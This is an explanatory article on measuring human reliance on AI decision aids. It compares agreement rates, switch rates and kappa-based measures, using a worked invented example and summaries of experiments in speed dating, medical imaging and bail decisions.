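# Agreement and switch rates as measures of reliance in categorical decisions

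## How a reliance experiment records a decision

In research on automated decision aids, reliance means acting on an aid's advice. A doctor who reads a scan with diagnostic software, or a judge who sees a computed risk score before setting bail, decides in each case whether to follow the recommendation. Researchers study that choice by showing people a series of cases, each with a recommendation, and counting how often they follow it. They count the same way whether the aid is a machine-learning model, a chatbot or an older piece of automation.

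In a categorical decision, a person picks one of a fixed set of options, such as fracture or no fracture, or release or detain. When the answer is a number, such as a price estimate, researchers can measure how far the person moves towards the advice. Categories have no such distance, so researchers can instead count how often the person's final answer matches the aid's. But a match doesn't necessarily show reliance, because a person and an aid that are both usually right will give the same answer most of the time, even if the person ignores the aid.

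### A single trial

Several research groups have asked people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. The task takes no special training, and the predictions can be checked against real answers. In the first experiment in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged forty such dates.

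The participant starts with a page about one dater and the person that dater met. It gives the age, gender and race of both, and shows how the dater divided 100 points among six qualities in a partner (attractiveness, sincerity, intelligence, fun, ambition and shared interests). It also shows how the dater scored this date on each quality, from one to ten. The participant predicts, yes or no, whether the dater wanted a second date. The screen then shows a machine-learning model's yes-or-no prediction, and the participant can keep or change the first prediction. The real daters had each stated whether they wanted a second date, so the researchers can mark every prediction right or wrong.

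Suppose the participant predicts yes, the model predicts no, and the participant then submits no. The dater had wanted to meet again. The researchers record three entries for this trial: the participant's initial answer (right), the model's advice (wrong) and the participant's final answer (wrong).

Other studies keep these steps and add to them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, also told participants whether the model agreed with them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked for a confidence rating with both the initial and the final answer, and put a short written explanation beside the AI's prediction. They then had participants pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read the explanation. The material people judge also varies. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023),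 in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, took more than 300 medical professionals through the same steps with knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy images.

Researchers usually settle in advance how often the aid will be right. Yin and colleagues picked dates so that the model in their first experiment got 80% of the first twenty correct. Tsuchiya and Baba used only models that were right on exactly 35 of 50 cases. Schemmer and colleagues had a classifier with an accuracy of 86% but chose reviews so that it was right on only half of those participants saw, which gave them plenty of wrong advice to study. An aid's accuracy in an experiment can therefore differ greatly from its accuracy elsewhere, and any count that depends on accuracy will differ too.

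### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) defines reliance as behaviour that follows from a system's advice, and treats trust as an attitude. This view of trust follows a 2004 review of trust in automation by John Lee and Katrina See, which describes trust roughly as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing decisions. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a client distrusts a bank advisor but concludes that taking the advice is their best option. A client who trusts the advisor may still reject a recommendation that looks mistaken. Scharowski and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by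 Mary Dzindolet and co-workers, whose participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Yin and colleagues counted how often participants followed the model, and at the end asked them to rate their trust in it from one to ten. They call both results trust, although an agreement rate, like a switch rate, only counts behaviour. The two measures showed a similar pattern in their experiments. The model's stated accuracy affected participants' trust ratings, and those who had read that the model was highly accurate followed it more often before they had seen any results. But the experiments used one task and one kind of participant, and Dzindolet's result is a reason not to infer either measure from the other.

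### Two-stage and one-stage designs

The speed-dating trial uses a two-stage design, in which the participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. Psychologists developed this procedure to study advice between people. They called it the judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is whoever makes the decision, and the name still appears in papers on AI.

In a one-stage design, the advice appears with the case and the participant answers once. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, tested both this design, which they call concurrent, and the two-stage design, which they call sequential. Participants in both experiments sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories. For the one-stage experiment they recruited 60 people, who saw the aid's suggestions highlighted among the category labels while they looked at the picture. Blocks of trials with this help alternated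 with blocks without it. For the two-stage experiment they recruited 75 other people, who chose a category unaided on every trial and could revise it once the aid's suggestions appeared.

A one-stage trial gives the researcher the advice, the final answer and the correct answer, but not the answer the person would have given alone. For a choice between two options, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, list four possible results: the person follows right advice, follows wrong advice, overrides right advice or overrides wrong advice. Tejeda and colleagues point out that when the final answer matches the advice, the person may have deferred to the advice or reached the same answer independently, and the researcher can't tell which from that trial.

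A two-stage trial also records the person's answer before they see the advice, and some researchers consider that answer necessary for measuring reliance at all. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the researcher has it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used two-stage procedures and 4 used one-stage procedures, so some used both. Two-stage procedures are probably less common in the wider literature, because the review selected studies that measure whether reliance was appropriate, and several of the usual measures for that need an initial answer. Researchers still use one-stage designs partly because people at work often see the aid's output before they have settled on an answer.

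### Eight possible patterns

Each of the three entries in a two-stage trial can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Cabitza and colleagues write them as three-digit codes, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so that 101 stands for a person who kept a right answer against wrong advice. In words, for a choice between two options:

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
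|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The aid confirms a right answer and the person keeps it |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The aid confirms a right answer and the person drops it anyway |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person keeps a right answer against wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gives up a right answer for the aid's wrong one |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person corrects a mistake by taking the aid's answer |
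| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person keeps a wrong answer against right advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The aid confirms a mistake and the person corrects it anyway |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The aid confirms a mistake and the person keeps it |

The speed-dating participant who switched from a correct yes to an incorrect no belongs in the fourth row. With three or more options, the table needs more rows because a person and an aid can both be wrong and still disagree.

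In half of these rows, the aid's answer matches the person's initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these rows from their measures of reliance. They argue that if the person keeps the answer, nobody can tell objectively whether they relied on the aid or on their own judgement. If the person abandons the answer after the aid has confirmed it, it is doubtful whether "reliance" describes the outcome. Their measures therefore use only the rows where the initial answer and the advice differ, so the person has to side with one or the other. Other researchers do classify the confirmed answers, and they disagree about which rows count as overreliance.

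### One hundred invented trials

An imaginary participant completes 100 two-option trials in a two-stage design. Working alone, the participant is right on 80 trials, while the aid is right on 90. Their errors are independent, so the participant is right 80% of the time whether the aid is right or wrong. Of the 90 trials where the aid is right, the participant is therefore right on 72 and wrong on 18. Of the 10 trials where the aid is wrong, the participant is right on 8 and wrong on 2. Real errors may not be independent, because a case that is hard for a person may also be hard for a model, but assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple.

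The person then sees the aid's advice and keeps their answer on all 74 trials where the two agree. They switch to the aid's answer on 9 of the 18 trials where only the aid is right, and on 2 of the 8 trials where only they are right, losing two right answers.

| Before the advice | Trials | Switches to the aid | Final answer matches the aid | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
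| Both wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the aid right | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All trials | 100 | 11 | 85 | 87 |

Final accuracy is 87%, seven points better than the person alone and three points short of the aid.

The figures are invented but plausible. The aid contradicts this person's initial answer on 26 of 100 trials, close to the 27% of cases in which the AI contradicted the first opinion in the medical studies of Cabitza and colleagues. The person switches to the aid's answer on 11 of those 26 trials, or 42%. On the speed-dating task with a single AI, Tsuchiya and Baba found that participants switched to the AI's answer on 43% of the trials where they had first disagreed, and that final answers matched the AI's on 82% of trials. The example resembles their study in these rates but not in accuracy. Their aid was weaker, right only 70% of the time,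 and participants' initial answers were right on about 64% of trials across the study's three tasks.

Suppose this person had submitted the same final answers in a one-stage study. The record would contain 81 trials on which the person followed right advice and 4 on which the person followed wrong advice, along with 9 overrides of right advice and 6 of wrong advice. It would include the total of 85 matches but not how each match came about. The 4 wrong matches would all look alike, although on 2 of them the aid drew the person away from a right answer and on the other 2 the person had made the same mistake unprompted. Schemmer and colleagues think that difference matters ethically as well as statistically, because in the first case the aid led the person into an error and in the second the person could not have solved the problem alone.

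*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians. It found agreement with the AI as high as 81%, while the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied greatly between the four medical areas studied.

The two-stage record shows that 74 of the invented person's 85 final matches were in place before the advice appeared, and 11 came about afterwards. The 11 switches look like reliance. The other 74 matches are harder to interpret, because someone who studied the advice and felt reassured would leave the same record as someone who never looked at it.

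## Overall agreement and why it runs high when both are usually right

The agreement rate is the share of all trials on which the final answer matches the advice. For the invented participant it is 85%. Researchers need only the advice and the final answer to calculate it, so they can use it in one-stage designs and with ordinary court or hospital records, where nobody noted what the judge or doctor thought before seeing the advice. They also don't need to know the correct answer, which helps when it becomes available late or never.

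Overall agreement remains a common measure. Raees and Papangelis left out papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, but still found overall agreement in 8 of the 22 papers they reviewed, often alongside a switch rate. Two papers from November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, use it as a behavioural measure of reliance.

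Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that treating accepted advice as reliance is only an approximation. In a two-option task, researchers can calculate how often people will match the advice without seeing it.

### Names and variants

Papers also call the agreement rate the agreement fraction (Yin and colleagues' term), agreement percentage, acceptance rate or adherence. "Acceptance" and "adherence" suggest that the person responded to the advice, but the calculation is usually the same. Some studies calculate the rate over a block of consecutive trials and call it a reliance rate.

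If the correct answers are known, researchers can calculate agreement with correct advice, which is the share of matches among trials where the aid is right, and agreement with wrong advice, which is the share among trials where it is wrong. In 2022, one group of researchers called these appropriate and inappropriate reliance. Campagner and colleagues list several such measures and find that none of them account for the person's initial answer.

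The effect of that omission shows up when the invented participant is set beside someone equally skilled who never looks at the aid:

| Measure | Person who ignores the aid | Invented participant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 100 trials | 74% | 85% |
| Agreement on the 90 trials where the aid is right | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement on the 10 trials where the aid is wrong | 20% | 40% |

With two options, a person who ignores the aid still matches right advice whenever they are right, and wrong advice whenever they are wrong. Splitting the count by whether the advice was right therefore doesn't remove coincidental agreement, the matches that would have occurred without the advice. The 90% in the middle row includes such matches, so it overstates how readily the participant accepted good advice. They took the aid's answer on only 9 of the 18 trials where it could have corrected a mistake.

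### How often independent answers match

The 74% comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of trials that the person gets right alone, and *q* the share that the aid gets right. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so person and aid match whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share *pq* of the trials and both are wrong on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Therefore:

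initial agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

For the invented participant, this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) uses the same expression as a baseline when comparing vision models' mistakes with those of human observers. The table gives the result for other accuracies.

| Person's accuracy alone | Aid 70% right | Aid 80% right | Aid 90% right | Aid 95% right |
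|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| 80% | 62% | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| 90% | 66% | 74% | 82% | 86% |
| 95% | 68% | 77% | 86% | 90.5% |

If a person and an adviser are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 90.25% of trials and both are wrong on 0.25%. They therefore agree on more than nine trials in ten even if the person never sees the advice.

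The formula can also be written as ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½), which makes the pattern in the table easier to see. Someone who guesses will match any aid half the time, but for anyone who does better than guessing, agreement rises with the aid's accuracy. A person who is right 80% of the time and ignores the advice will match a 70%-accurate aid on 62% of trials and a 90%-accurate aid on 74%. An experimenter who compared the two aids by agreement would find 12 percentage points more "reliance" on the better one, although the person had relied on neither. Comparing experts with beginners creates the same problem, because experts will match a good aid more often through skill alone.

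Agreement in real data can come close to what the formula predicts. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 41,000 two-option judgements from ten earlier datasets and compared the AI's answers with those of people who had not seen them. In one dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so the formula gives 75.8% agreement, and actual agreement was 78%. In another, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula gives 50.7% agreement, and actual agreement was 51%. Averaged over all ten datasets, people and the AI gave the same answer in about 67% of cases before any advice.

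Coincidental matches may also affect the link between agreement and trust. Raees and Papangelis note that people may highly trust a system that aligns with them, whether or not they have assessed its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.43 between scores on a trust questionnaire and agreement with the AI. People who trusted the AI may have followed its advice more, but people who already shared its answers may also have come to trust it. The paper also reports negative correlations within its separate explanation conditions, so the overall figure is weak evidence for either interpretation.

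### Shared errors and easy cases

When the person's errors and the aid's tend to fall on the same cases, initial agreement is higher than the formula predicts.

Suppose the share of trials on which both are right exceeds *pq* by *c*. If neither accuracy has changed, the share where only the person is right must fall by *c*, as must the share where only the aid is right. The share where both are wrong then rises by *c*, so initial agreement rises by 2*c*. If the person is right on 80% of trials and the aid on 90%, initial agreement can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the person is also wrong on every trial the aid gets wrong, and 70% if they are never wrong on the same trial.

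The person's and the aid's errors can overlap just because some cases are harder than others. In a set of 100 cases, for example, 50 might be so easy that both always get them right. On the other 50, the person is right 60% of the time and the aid 80%, independently. Their overall accuracy is then 80% and 90%. They agree on all 50 easy cases and 28 of the hard ones, so their agreement is 78%, compared with 74% if their errors were independent across all 100 cases.

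The datasets of Berger and colleagues show an overlap of this kind. The AI was right on 77% of cases. On 21% of all cases the AI was right and the unaided person was wrong, and on 13% the person was right and the AI was wrong. By subtraction, people were right on roughly 73% of the cases the AI got right and about 57% of those it got wrong. Part of this gap may come from pooling ten tasks of different difficulty, but that is also a way easy cases raise agreement.

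### How little switching adds

Advice can raise agreement only on the trials where the person and the aid first disagreed. If nobody abandons an answer that the aid has confirmed, the final matches consist of the initial matches plus the switches:

agreement rate = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch rate

The invented participant switched in 42% of initial disagreements. With that switch rate, the formula gives an overall agreement of 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.42, or 85%.

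| Switch rate | Agreement if initial agreement is 50% | Agreement if initial agreement is 74% | Agreement if initial agreement is 90.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 74% | 90.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 75% | 87% | 95.3% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 97.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the running example, agreement is 26 points higher when the person always follows the aid than when they always ignore it, so raising the switch rate by 10 points raises agreement by 2.6 points. That increase is hard to detect in a small study, since an agreement rate of 85% measured over 100 independent trials has a standard error of about 3.6 points. When the person and the aid are each right 95% of the time, the same increase in switching raises agreement by less than one point.

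Two studies can therefore report the same agreement rate for quite different behaviour. A rate of 87% could come from a person who starts at 74% agreement and switches on half of the disagreements. It could also come from someone who starts at 82%, as two 90%-accurate judges would, and switches on just over a quarter of disagreements.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), like Schemmer and colleagues, excludes trials on which the participant's initial answer already matched the AI's. This exclusion is impossible with one-stage data, which include no initial answer.

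### Cohen's kappa and what it corrects

Researchers who compare two raters have long worried about agreement by chance. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A Cohen's kappa of zero means no more agreement than expected by chance, and one means perfect agreement. Expected agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. If a person and an aid each answer "fracture" on half of the cases, they would match half the time by labeling at random in those proportions, so expected agreement is 0.5.

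With balanced labels like these, the person who ignores the aid has a kappa of (0.74 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.48. The invented participant, with 85% agreement, has a kappa of 0.70 if the final answers are still evenly split. Kappa removes the matches that label frequencies alone would produce, but most of the coincidental agreement remains because it comes from both raters looking at the case and getting it right.

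*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows the same thing in a randomised trial of real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk assessment recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge received the recommendation in a random selection of cases. In the other 943 cases only the researchers had the recommendation, so it could not have influenced the judge's decision, but the two still matched 69.9% of the time. The paper's counts give a kappa of about 0.30 for these cases.

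Kappa also changes with the mix of cases. If 90 cases in 100 have no fracture, a person who ignores the aid still agrees with it on 74% of cases, provided that each is as accurate on cases with a fracture as on cases without one. But both now answer "no fracture" most of the time, so expected agreement rises to about 65%, and kappa falls from 0.48 to 0.25 even though the person ignores the aid just as before.

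Another version of kappa corrects for accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) called it error consistency and applied it to human observers and image-recognition models. The researcher marks every answer right or wrong, then calculates kappa on those marks. Expected agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the agreement expected between two independent judges with accuracies *p* and *q*. The person who ignores the aid scores zero, which is the correct score for a measure of reliance.

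The score stays at zero only if the errors are independent. In the example with 50 easy cases, a person who ignores the aid agrees with it on 78% of trials and scores 0.15. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for image-recognition models, reports scores between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models that classified the same images separately. If errors overlapped that much in the running example, initial agreement would be between 78% and 86%, so someone who had never seen the advice could match the participant's 85%. This range is only a guide to what is possible, because classifying images differs from reading scans or setting bail.

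A second difficulty is that advice changes the person's accuracy, and so changes the baseline. The invented participant's final answers are right on 87% of trials, which gives an expected agreement of about 80% and a score of 0.26. If the formula uses the unaided accuracy of 80% instead, the score is (0.85 − 0.74) ÷ 0.26, or 0.42, which equals the switch rate. But a researcher who knows the unaided accuracy has either recorded initial answers or run a group without advice, and can compare the answers directly.

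A very accurate aid also makes error consistency a poor measure of reliance. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its error consistency with people must approach zero. Suppose an aid is always right and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person accepts half of the aid's corrections, final accuracy and agreement both reach 90%. The agreement expected from the two accuracies alone is also 90%, so error consistency is zero, even though the person switched on half of the disagreements.

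### Four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues compared agreement with measures of influence in four two-stage studies of clinicians. Twelve radiologists looked for injuries in 120 knee scans, 21 medical professionals read 20 heart traces, and seven orthopaedists looked for fractures in 12 spinal X-rays. In the largest study, 274 participants assessed up to 90 short endoscopy videos each. (These numbers add up to 314, but the article's stated total is 330.) The endoscopy study supplied about 12,000 of the 15,000 decisions, so it dominates any pooled figure.

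Their influence index is the chance-adjusted agreement between the final answer and the AI, minus the chance-adjusted agreement between the initial answer and the AI. They adjust for chance with a statistic from the same family as kappa. Like kappa, this statistic alone would leave most coincidental agreement in place. Subtracting the initial agreement removes it, because matches that were there from the start count in both terms.

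| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Changes to the AI's answer, as a share of all trials | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee scans | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

Endoscopy had the highest agreement but only the third-highest influence. The X-ray and knee studies differed by one point in agreement, but the X-ray study had the highest influence of the four and the knee study had the lowest. In the endoscopy study, changes of mind account for 7 of the 81 points of agreement, and the other 74 were there before the advice. For the knee scans, 68 points were there before the advice. The radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the AI 80%, so the formula for independent errors predicts 67% agreement before the advice.

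The overall index of zero for the knee scans is hard to reconcile with the article's breakdowns of that study by expertise, confidence and skill, in which every subgroup has a positive index, from 0.03 to 0.18. Influence was small whether the overall value or the subgroup values are right.

The X-ray study also shows that switch rates can be underestimated when people abandon answers that the AI has confirmed. The orthopaedists changed their diagnosis on 24% of trials, but moved to the AI's answer on only 19%. With two options, the other 5% must be trials where they first agreed with the AI and then changed their answer. Initial agreement was therefore about 58%, and they switched on 19 of every 42 disagreements, or 45%. Calculating the rate from initial and final agreement alone, assuming that nobody abandons a shared answer, would give 33%. Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians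 with low confidence made more changes for the worse than for the better, largely because they dropped right answers that the AI had confirmed. They suggest that such clinicians may begin to doubt the AI when it agrees with them. The study's seven participants are too few to estimate how often people abandon shared answers, but the results are a reason to check that assumption in other data.

The influence index also has a limitation, because its possible range depends on initial agreement. The invented participant's kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.70, an index of 0.22. If both person and aid were right 95% of the time, the same switch rate of 42% would raise kappa from 0.81 to 0.89, an index of only 0.08. The index measures how much the advice changed overall agreement, so a low value may mean either that people resisted the advice or that they already agreed with most of it.

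Campagner and colleagues propose another measure, appropriate influence, based on whether people used the advice well more often than chance would predict. It was slightly positive for the heart traces, at 0.04, and negative elsewhere, falling to −0.59 for the knee scans. When someone is already right and the advice agrees, this counts as good use only if their confidence rises. Clinicians who were right, saw right advice and remained equally sure therefore lower the score, so a negative value does not necessarily mean they handled the advice badly.

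### When agreement is still a usable measure

Coincidental agreement matters less when people seldom find the right answer alone. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 students difficult visual puzzles, each with eight options for the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty students working without help were right 24.6% of the time. Another twenty saw the AI's answer with an explanation written by a language model, and they chose that answer 84.2% of the time when it was right.

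A student can match a right answer by coincidence only by solving the puzzle independently. At the unaided rate, coincidence would account for about 25 of the 84 points. Cohen and colleagues don't say whether the unaided students did better on the puzzles that the AI solved. The AI solved six in ten puzzles, so even if all the unaided successes were on those, coincidence could account for at most 41 points. At least half of the matches would still be due to the AI's help. This assumes that the two groups had equally hard puzzles, which isn't certain, because the researchers picked items separately for the different AI conditions.

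Agreement with wrong advice can also reveal reliance when people are very accurate alone. Someone who errs on 5% of cases will match wrong advice about 5% of the time by coincidence, if errors are independent. An agreement rate of 40% on trials with wrong advice would be hard to explain without reliance, unless people and the aid tend to err on the same cases.

Agreement can also be used to compare randomised groups that see the same cases and the same advice. Coincidental matches should be equally common in each group, apart from sampling error, so they cancel when one agreement rate is subtracted from the other. The result equals the difference in switch rates multiplied by (1 − initial agreement), so it has the right sign but understates the change in behaviour. In the running example, if the groups' switch rates differed by ten percentage points, their agreement rates would differby only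 2.6.

A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues meets these conditions. They randomly assigned 80 students to four groups, which all answered the same ten law-school admission test questions with the same AI predictions. Agreement with correct advice was 62.5% among students who saw only the prediction. It was 55.0% when they also saw the AI's stated probabilities, 68.3% with explanations by a human expert and 89.2% with explanations by a language model. Coincidence is unlikely to explain the gap of almost 27 points between the prediction-only group and the group that also read the language model's explanations.

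Students who read the explanations also did better when the AI was wrong. They rejected its answer and found the right one 47.5% of the time, against 27.5% for students who saw the prediction alone. The model had written a sentence or two about every option, which may have helped students work out the answer. If so, agreement with right advice would rise because students understood the question better, rather than simply because they were more willing to defer. A controlled comparison can show that the explanations changed the answers, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether students deferred more or reasoned better.

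*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* controlled for one source of distortion, variation in the AI's accuracy. It tested an AI that combines separate predictions from different kinds of input, and kept the combined advice 75% accurate whether those predictions agreed or conflicted. Showing participants the separate predictions raised adherence when those predictions agreed. The advice was no more accurate on those trials, so accuracy can't explain the rise. Participants also caught fewer of the AI's errors, so the higher adherence was not in itself an improvement.

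The bail trial also provides a randomised comparison, but between cases rather than people. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it, and in 69.9% of the cases where the judge didn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. Without this comparison, the 75.5% might suggest that the judge usually defers to the algorithm. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The 5.6 points are a net figure. If the recommendation drew the judge towards it in some cases and away from it in others, the two effects would partly cancel, and the number of decisions it changed would be larger.

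## The switch rate on trials of initial disagreement

The switch rate leaves out every trial on which the person and the aid already agreed. Of the trials with initial disagreement, it is the share on which the final answer matches the advice:

switch rate = initial disagreements that end in a match ÷ all initial disagreements

The invented participant's switch rate is 11 ÷ 26, or 42%. Someone who ignores the aid has a switch rate of 0%, however accurate the person and the aid are, and someone who always adopts the aid's answer has a rate of 100%.

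People's reports give some support for preferring this count. *Why not both?* (2023) asked participants to rate how much they had relied on a model. On 29% of the trials where they agreed with it, they rated their reliance below three out of seven, which suggests they had mostly followed their own judgement. On trials where they switched, their reliance ratings were 33% higher, while their trust ratings were only about 6% higher.

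The switch rate depends partly on accuracy, because accuracy determines which disagreements occur. The invented participant switches on half of the disagreements where the aid is right and a quarter of those where it is wrong. If the aid were right on only 70 trials, a participant with the same habits would switch on 13 of 38 disagreements, or 34%. The fall from 42% to 34% would look like growing caution, although the person would still treat good and bad advice exactly as before. Comparisons of switch rates are therefore safest when everyone sees the same cases and the same advice.

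### Other ways to count switches

Papers also report switching with other denominators, and the results can look very different. The running example gives these figures:

| Count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 11 switches ÷ 26 disagreements | 42% |
| Switches as a share of all trials | 11 switches ÷ 100 trials | 11% |
| Any change of answer, as a share of all trials | 11 changes ÷ 100 trials | 11% |
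| Final answers that match the recommendation | 85 matches ÷ 100 recommendations | 85% |

The share of all trials that end in a switch equals the switch rate multiplied by the share of trials with disagreement. This share falls as people and aids become more accurate, because they disagree less often. If the person and the aid were each right 95% of the time, they would disagree on 9.5% of trials, and a switch rate of 42% would produce switches on 4% of all trials. In the endoscopy study, clinicians moved to the AI's answer on 7% of trials, which is roughly 27% of the trials on which they disagreed with it, if nobody abandoned an answer they shared with the AI.

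In some experiments, participants receive advice on only some of the trials. If the invented participant had also completed 100 trials without advice, the 11 switches would be 5.5% of all trials but still 11% of recommendations.

Counting any change of answer adds cases where the person drops an answer that the aid has confirmed. The invented participant never does this, so the second and third rows of the table are equal. In practice, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found it in 0.68% of cases, whereas the orthopaedists in the spinal X-ray study did it on about 5% of trials. With more than two options, the person can also switch to an answer that neither they nor the aid first gave. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), in which people labelled news articles as left, centre or right, analyses changes of any kind over all 372 decisions,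 and separately analyses movement towards the AI's label among decisions that began in disagreement.

A switch can be defined strictly or leniently. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection, participants made five guesses from transcripts and could then submit their own guesses, an AI's guesses or a mixture. The paper counts a switch only if the participant submits an AI guess that differs from their own. It also describes a lenient definition that would count any AI guess a participant submits, even an identical one. In the running example, the lenient count could range from 11 to 85, depending on how often the person submitted the aid's answer when it matched their own.

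### The speed-dating experiments

Yin and colleagues calculated both an agreement rate and a switch rate for each participant, so their experiments show how the same change in behaviour affects each measure.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier dates, and told others nothing about its accuracy. These statements were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They picked forty dates on which all four models made identical predictions, so everyone saw the same advice on the same dates. Half of the groups could also earn ten cents for each correct final answer, but this had no detectable effect on either measure.

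After twenty dates, participants saw a feedback screen with their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They then judged the other twenty. The researchers expressed the influence of stated accuracy as eta squared (η²), the share of the variation between participants that a factor accounts for:

| | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.049 |
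| After feedback | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

All six effects are statistically significant but small, and the largest accounts for 6% of the variation. Stated accuracy mattered much less once people had seen how the model performed, but in both halves its effect on switching was about twice its effect on agreement.

When the researchers compared the ten groups in pairs after feedback, they found no significant differences in agreement rate but five in switch rate. Four of the five were between a group told the accuracy was 60% and a group told it was 90% or 95%. The agreement rate alone would have shown that stated accuracy still mattered, but not which groups differed.

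A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90% for a model that was right on either 55% or 100% of the first twenty dates. The third, with 1,042 people, varied the model's accuracy on the first twenty dates and then gave everyone identical predictions on the last twenty. The table gives the p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large if the factor had no effect:

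| Comparison | Agreement rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated 60% or 90%, before feedback, model 55% right | 0.033 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Stated 60% or 90%, before feedback, model 100% right | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Stated 60% or 90%, after feedback, model 55% right | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Stated 60% or 90%, after feedback, model 100% right | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Observed 55%, 80% or 100%, stated 50% | 0.032 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
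| Observed 55%, 80% or 100%, stated 90% | 0.005 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The two measures differ most in the third experiment. Among people told that the model was 50% accurate, its observed accuracy had a barely significant effect on agreement but a clear effect on switching. In the third row, neither measure shows an effect, so the switch rate does not always produce small p-values.

The switch rate was also not always the more sensitive measure. In the first experiment, agreement rose significantly from the first half to the second in all ten groups, but switching rose significantly in only seven. Participants may have chosen the model's answer on their own more often in the second half, perhaps because they had begun to anticipate its predictions. That would raise agreement without any extra switching.

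### Why switching showed larger effects

A change in switching moves agreement by a smaller amount, but this compressed scale does not explain weaker effects on agreement, as measured by η² and similar statistics. These statistics compare the difference between groups with the spread of scores within them, and compression shrinks both equally.

Suppose two groups have average switch rates of 40% and 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points within each group. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 0.4. If everyone has an initial agreement of 74%, the groups' average agreement rates differ by 2.6 points and the standard deviation within each group is 6.5 points, so Cohen's d is still 0.4.

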